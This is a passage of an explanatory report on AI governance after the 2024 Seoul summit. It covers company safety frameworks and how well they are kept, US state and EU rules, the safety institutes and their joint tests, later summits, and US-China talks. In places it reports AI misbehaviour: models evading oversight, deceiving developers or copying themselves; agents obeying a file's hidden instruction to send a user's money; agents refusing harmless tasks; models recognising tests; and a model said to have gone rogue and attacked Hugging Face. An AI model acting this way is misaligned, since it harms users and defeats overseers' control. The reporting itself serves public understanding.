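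Still, the plan could build on institutes that already existed or were on the way. Japan and Singapore had followed Britain and the United States in creating them, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, and the EU had suggested that its new AI Office would do the same job. CSIS counted the growth in institutes and the agreement to connect them as substantive results of the summit. A network would let a small institute use tests it lacked the resources to develop alone, and governments could set one up without new laws or the companies' consent. Access to unreleased models would be harder to get, and the statement did nothing to secure it.

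### What the ministers signed

Ministers met in Seoul on May 22. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

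Three countries that had joined the Bletchley Declaration are missing from this list: Brazil, China and Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand are new. China sent representatives to Seoul, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says they "engaged" in the day's discussions on safety, but gives no reason why China did not sign. Attendance was lower than at Bletchley Park. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported that 19 countries were represented, so some governments probably signed without sending anyone.

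Much of the ministerial statement is about innovation and inclusivity, including low-power chips, digital education and small companies' access to computing resources. Its section on safety is the most specific agreement governments reached in Seoul, and it gives examples of severe risk, which the companies' text does not. The ministers recognized that a model could pose such a risk if it could meaningfully help "non-state actors" to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. This wording leaves out help to a government's own weapons program, which Anthropic, for example, covered with a separate threshold in its framework.

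The ministers' other example is a model that can evade human oversight, or tends to, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. At Bletchley Park, governments had written only of "unintended issues of control". The new wording describes behavior that a laboratory can try to test for, though the ministers also said they needed more evidence about models that act with a high degree of independence.

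The governments recognized their own role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their countries, and in promoting credible outside tests of models that could pose severe risks. They also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

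Shared thresholds would have filled the largest gap in the companies' commitments. Anyone could have compared OpenAI's or xAI's threshold for biological weapons with the one 27 governments had accepted, and asked the company to justify a looser threshold. But the ministers did not promise to adopt any of the proposals and did not say who would draft them.

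## Were the Seoul commitments kept, and which became law?

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, the promise that is easiest to check. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promise to halt a model whose risks they could not contain. California and New York now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has a comparable code. Neither state's law sets its own rule for when a company must halt a model, and there is little direct evidence that lawmakers took the idea of a published framework from Seoul.

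### Who published a framework

In September 2024, five months before the deadline of February 10, 2025, only four companies had a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). METR counted 12 by March 2025 and the same number in December. The final version of xAI's framework did not come out until August 2025.

Eight signatories had not published a framework for severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of them had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks. 01.AI and MiniMax had joined only three days before the deadline. The other six, including IBM and Samsung, were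 among the 16 companies that signed in Seoul and had nine months to prepare.

At least two signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a safety framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a twice-yearly report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks. Z.ai's case is odd because its chief executive signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework. It may therefore have an unpublished one, but that would not satisfy the Seoul text.

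### What the frameworks contain

METR's comparison checks whether each framework includes certain elements but doesn't grade their quality. Every signatory had promised to set thresholds, but METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the 12 frameworks. Those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Nine frameworks gave conditions for halting deployment. Only six companies' frameworks had both elements and conditions for halting development: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So in December 2025, fewer than a third of the signatories had a framework with the main elements they had promised.

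Researchers at SaferAI, a group that studies AI companies' risk management, graded the same 12 documents in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0 to 100%. Definite commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference.

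Low scores were likely by this standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The researchers also judged only written commitments, so a careful company that writes little would score badly. And SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. But the low scores are harder to excuse given that a company could have scored 54%, three times the median, by copying the best provision on each criterion from its competitors.

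The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and relies more on personal judgment. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Mistral and xAI failed, as did the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The overall grades are a poor measure of compliance with Seoul because they also cover matters such as military contracts and user privacy. The separate grade for safety frameworks is a better measure, and it ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for Mistral and DeepSeek.

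Mistral replied that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, which may justify different safeguards but doesn't explain why the company has published no framework. Meta published one while also releasing models for download.

### The earlier promises to the White House

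Seven of these companies had made similar promises before Seoul. In July 2023 they agreed with the Biden administration on eight voluntary commitments, including outside testing, protection of model weights and public reports on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no criteria in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every criterion separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI met the most, at 83%, and Apple the fewest, at 13%.

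Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit its finding that 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Companies have good reasons not to describe security measures in detail, so they may protect model weights better than the 17% average suggests. The highest average, 92% for labeling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because the researchers gave credit to the half of the companies that made no models producing audio or images.

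The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the three assessments.

| Company | Framework score in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute | White House promises met, by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
| Google | 20% | C | 77% |
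| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | D | Did not sign |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in every column. Whether Meta or Google ranks higher depends on the method. SaferAI's researchers, who read only the frameworks, found that Meta's had more explicit commitments and that Google's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

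### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document describing how a developer built and tested a model. On April 9, with the card still missing, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American safety institute had tested the model. Google published a six-page card about a week later and a longer report in late June.

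In August 2025, members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, which had 60 signatories according to press reports and 63 according to the group's website. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), cites commitment VIII, on explaining how outsiders take part in assessing risks. It also argues that labeling a model "experimental" is no excuse, because a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it.

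Google DeepMind responded that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. A spokesperson said that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

The lawmakers were right that an open preview is a deployment in the ordinary sense. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a model and does not mention model cards, so the delay alone is not a clear breach. Google's silence about government testing is harder to defend, because Commitment VIII covers that question and Google could have answered it in one sentence in March.

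Nolan noted that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model. That reason is at least consistent with the Seoul commitments, which apply only to frontier AI, since OpenAI had stronger models at the time. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share test results.

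### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In the most controversial, version 3.0 of February 2026, the company turned several binding promises into recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow on its own. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of those promises was to consider pausing development and deployment.

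Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and could verify that the others had. The usual argument for this condition is that if one company stops alone, competitors who may be less careful will overtake it and the danger will remain. The institute objected that the companies had not defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

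The institute's reviewers found the same retreat at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

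Two months later, Anthropic was more cautious than Russell's remark would suggest. In April 2026 it gave its model Mythos only to a limited set of vetted organizations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* judged this decision consistent with the Seoul commitments, but added that no authority could have forced Anthropic to make it and that another company might have chosen differently.

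Under the Seoul commitments, a company may move a threshold, replace a safeguard or rewrite its whole framework, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold is in the Seoul text itself, so a company can't remove it by changing its framework. That promise, in commitment IV, makes no exception for what competitors do. A company that says it will stop only when others stop has therefore contradicted it, even if it explains why.

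A plain breach would require a company to judge that a model's risk exceeded its own threshold and go ahead anyway. No such case is publicly known among the signatories. Companies can also avoid a breach by moving the threshold first. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained those limits, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out. xAI arguably broke no promise, because the earlier document was only a draft, but a threshold is of little use if the company can remove it after a model has passed it.

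### From promise to legal duty

California was the first state to require safety frameworks by law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and the bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June.

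Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. The New York and Illinois texts follow the same pattern, as does the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that contained an early version of the FRONTIER Act. If a company's framework says it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, skipping the test would break the law in California even if the model turned out to be harmless, whereas under the Seoul commitments the company would have faced only criticism.

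In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the Act.

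The table draws on CSIS, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the state texts, developers must publish a framework only if they also meet a revenue threshold, which is $500 million a year in California and New York.

| | Models covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside audits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | "Frontier AI", defined by comparison with the best current models | None | Company explains outsiders' role, "if at all" | None |
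| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used them | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | 72 hours; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Optional, with the same disclosure | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ); 24 hours if the risk is imminent | Required for large developers | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
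| EU code of practice | At least 10^25 operations, or chosen by the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions | None in the code; the AI Act is binding |

For Illinois, the Future of Privacy Forum gives a reporting deadline of 72 hours, while CSIS puts it at 15 days.

Incident reporting is the clearest advance on Seoul. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California and New York now require developers to report four kinds:

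- a theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- a loss of control that leads to death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A company must report the last kind even if nobody has been hurt. The EU's list is wider and includes serious disruption of infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights.

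The state laws cover fewer models than the EU's. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models, all from xAI or OpenAI, had passed 10^26 operations and about 15 more had passed 10^25, according to CSIS. The count of three is probably too low, since Anthropic has written a framework to comply with the California law and would be unlikely to have done so if it thought it was exempt.

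The penalties are small for companies of this size. In California, the fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. It is also unclear what would count as a violation. A company that writes "we may pause" is much harder to penalize than one that writes "we will pause", so fines could encourage vaguer frameworks.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework describing how it meets its duties in California and the EU. SaferAI's researchers considered it less comprehensive than the Responsible Scaling Policy of the time. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026, may therefore not have been the document that California enforces. Even if it was, state law generally lets developers change their frameworks as long as they publish the changes.

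Lawmakers also removed some of the strongest provisions before the bills were signed. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, and both the RAISE Act and SB 53 required outside audits at some stage. Under the signed laws, a company in either state must halt only if its own framework requires it.

### Did Seoul cause the laws?

The Seoul commitments probably led more companies to publish frameworks. The number of frameworks tripled between September 2024 and March 2025, and the commitments' deadline was in February. No other requirement fell due in those months. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Some of the eight new frameworks might have appeared anyway, but probably not so many at once.

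The case that the Seoul commitments directly influenced the laws is much weaker. Both call for companies to assess risks, set thresholds, choose safeguards and publish their plans. But industry practice could explain this resemblance just as well, since METR had proposed such policies in 2023 and some companies had adopted them before Seoul. Anthropic also proposed a transparency framework for legislators in 2025, while the states were debating their bills. The wording of SB 53 fits the industry explanation slightly better. Its thresholds identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which is close to how companies define theirs, whereas the Seoul thresholds mark the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable.

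In California, SB 1047 is an even better explanation for SB 53. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, and it would have required developers to write and publish a safety protocol. Its threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. After vetoing the bill, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which favored transparency. Wiener returned with SB 53, which kept the protocol requirement and dropped the most contested parts of SB 1047, such as the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. This sequence explains SB 53 without the Seoul commitments. After SB 53 passed, New York moved its own bill closer to California's, and CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had become a benchmark.

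CSIS attributes the broader similarity to "coevolution", meaning that the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the study on the White House promises, worked on both the EU code and Newsom's report. These people knew the Seoul commitments well, so the commitments probably had some influence, but it can't be separated from the influence of everything else they knew.

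The Seoul commitments may have mattered more by making regulation harder for developers to oppose. By the time California passed SB 53, most of the large American developers had already written a framework and publicly promised to follow it. They could still object to fines and audits, but they could not easily argue that publishing a safety plan was too great a burden.

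## What became of the summits and safety institutes after 2024?

Governments held further summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, but the hosts shifted the agenda toward investment, access and economic development. Neither meeting produced the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The safety institutes survived under new names. The British one now tests most leading models and has a growing budget, while the American one has little money, no permanent director and little influence on government decisions. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and alert each other to serious incidents, though they have published few details.

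### San Francisco and the joint tests

The network of institutes that leaders had called for in Seoul first met in San Francisco on November 20–21, 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became chair. China was not a member.

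The members agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, reproducible, repeated over time and open to many stakeholders. These criteria don't settle how much risk is too much, the question ministers had hoped to make progress on before Paris. Most of the meeting's practical results were on other subjects. Governments and foundations committed just over $11 million to research on AI-generated content, and the network reported on its first joint test.

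The American, British and Singaporean institutes had run that test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. They looked at its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its abilities in several languages. The most useful finding was that small differences in testing method could change the results. Two governments could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

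Singapore led the second test, in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes gave two downloadable models prompts in ten languages. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or attempts to talk the model out of its own rules. Speakers of each language then judged the answers. Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, usually within 10 to 15% of the English results. In Kiswahili, Malay and some other languages, a model sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway.

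The third test, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, and neither of the two models passed more than about 57% in any language. The best scores in the earlier chat-based test were around 99%.

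Agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots, but these figures overstate the difference. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted an agent as failing if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, couldn't use the tools. A low score could therefore mean that a model was dangerous, overcautious or bad at using tools.

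The institutes also used other AI models to grade the agents. These grades differed from those of human graders in 23 to 28% of cases, usually because they were too lenient. In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, which Britain led, the agents encountered faults in the test environment on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated their abilities.

The institutes said they ran these exercises mainly to improve their methods, and they did learn a good deal about them. But none of the three tests examined whether AI models could help with biological or chemical weapons, the first example of severe risk that ministers had given in Seoul. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third test.

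The institutes also divided the work unevenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth can't fully explain the division. The two countries may have chosen their roles. Still, an institute that has only translated and graded other people's tests may struggle to check a developer's claims on its own.

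### The refusals in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on February 10–11, 2025, and co-chaired it with India. About 60 signatories, including China, backed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered access to the technology, jobs, energy use and competition. On safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but added no thresholds.

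The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. Their objections differed, though Startups Magazine attributed both refusals to concerns about national security and global governance. Britain complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. It may also have suited Britain not to break with Washington.

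US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI through "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, criticized European rules on technology companies, and suggested that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because these protect them from competitors. He also warned that hostile governments could use AI for surveillance and propaganda. His message to allies that caution was the greater danger was a change from the Biden administration, which had helped found the network of safety institutes only three months earlier.

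Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted later meetings to spend more time on security risks and the speed of AI progress.

### New names in London and Washington

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore paid less attention to everyday social harms but continued to work on the catastrophic risks that had led Sunak to found it.

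The American change went further. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that Lutnick was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still sign voluntary testing agreements with developers, and it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, two tasks with little connection to safety. The statement's list of tasks doesn't mention loss of control, but it doesn't rule out work on it.

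In 2026 the center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the center's work isn't limited to systems beyond human ability. The task list now in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to Lutnick's, with "SI" in place of "AI".

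In April 2026 the White House removed the center's director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The two institutes also differ greatly in funding. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's yearly budget at about £66 million, or roughly $88 million. The American center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the center into law, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year.

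| | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Testing agreements | The major frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The British staff figure comes from the annual report of DSIT, the technology ministry. DSIT also reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The American staff comparison comes from Transformer. In October 2026, the British government announced another £120 million for its institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

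On paper, the American center has access to models from five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing before release. The Commerce Department later removed a description of those three from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in recent safety documents, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, and its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

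The public also sees less of the American center's work. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. On November 24, the center released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. Such guidance is useful, but it doesn't tell the public what tests of actual models found.

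Britain's institute publishes more. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of tests in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and found that developers' safeguards were improving, according to the UK government. But its testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tried.

### The network changes its name

The international network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). In its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government said that Britain had taken over as coordinator and that the name change reflected the network's long-term priorities and the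 pace of AI development.

The new name accurately describes what the network had been doing. In 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises testers to decide what a test is for before choosing one, keep settings comparable, work hard to draw out a model's full abilities, and check the logs for faults. The joint tests had run into most of the problems this advice addresses. The United States is still a member, and the guidance builds on an American document. The network plans to work next on guidance for testing agents.

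### New Delhi, and Geneva in 2027

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit. Nearly 90 countries and international organizations endorsed its declaration, the first since Bletchley Park to be endorsed by the United States, Britain and China together. It was easy to endorse because it is voluntary and mostly concerns economic growth, wider access to AI and its use in science and public services. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of seven themes, and the main proposal under it was a shared collection of testing tools and good practice.

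Companies made new commitments in New Delhi, but these did not build on the ones from Seoul or cover halting a dangerous model. Leading American developers and several Indian ones promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in employment. They also promised to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, a weakness the network's tests had shown.

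Although the United States signed, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21–22, 2027. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of carrying out these priorities, and the event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028. Under the Swiss plans, the summit could return to discussing severe risks, but the plans don't mention thresholds or a review of the companies' promises.

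### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific review that Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park has stayed closest to its original purpose. Yoshua Bengio's team published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, and about 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The United States backed the first report but not the second.

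The 2026 report describes fast but uneven progress, with the largest gains in mathematics, programming and autonomous work. It notes that several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability might not show up until after release. Bengio's team found early signs of behaviors relevant to loss of control but judged that current systems could not yet cause the serious scenarios. Experts disagreed about how likely those scenarios were to become possible.

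Some of this has quickly become outdated. According to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. This was a loss of control outside the laboratory, though far from a catastrophe. A yearly report can't keep up with events like this, and Bengio's team had already begun publishing shorter updates between editions in late 2025.

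Governments use the report mainly as a shared source of facts. No government has to respond to it, and it has not settled political disagreements about what to do, nor was it meant to. But it can save lawmakers from arguing over what the evidence is. For example, the experts Governor Newsom asked to advise California on frontier AI cited the first edition in their own report.

### The United States and China

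China has never belonged to the network, and the summits gave it few chances to discuss severe risks with the United States. The two governments have begun discussing these risks directly. At a May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first session during trade talks in September.

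Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two sides agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House put both in writing. But its announcement leaves out when the channel will open, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other, according to a Greek report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). These details would matter if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers. China might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation, but only if officials already knew whom to call and were willing to admit an embarrassing failure.

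US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described a more ambitious agenda, saying the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On November 10 he added that both sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

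Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither gave details. Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

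### Was safety dropped, or did the work move?

The summit texts alone suggest that governments lost interest in AI safety. The Bletchley Declaration was mainly about frontier AI and catastrophic harm. By the New Delhi summit, safety was one of seven themes, and no official review had checked whether the Seoul signatories had published their frameworks. The name changes are weaker evidence of lost interest, because "security" in the British institute's name still covers weapons and cyberattacks, and the network was already working mostly on measurement when it removed "safety" from its title.

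Defenders of the technical bodies can cite results that no declaration achieved. The British institute struggled to get access to unreleased models before the Seoul summit. It now has agreements with the major developers and finds weaknesses that the developers report in their own safety documents. The institute could not do this work at a two-day meeting of ministers, and it can probably continue the work without further summits.

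But the institutes took over only the job of measuring risk, and nobody took over deciding how much risk to accept. Neither institute can stop a release, and the network does not set limits. The technical work is also less secure than it looks, since one administration stopped the American center from publishing its assessments without changing any law.

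## Which AI safety bills did Congress consider in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress considered proposals ranging from licensing the most powerful AI models to creating a small institute that would test models only with their developers' consent. None passed either chamber. Committees approved only the milder proposals, which expired when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. During that Congress, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to tell the government about their largest models, but President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term.

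### The hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chair, Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold.

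Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for specific reforms. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman named three:

- a new agency that would license work on models above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the license away;
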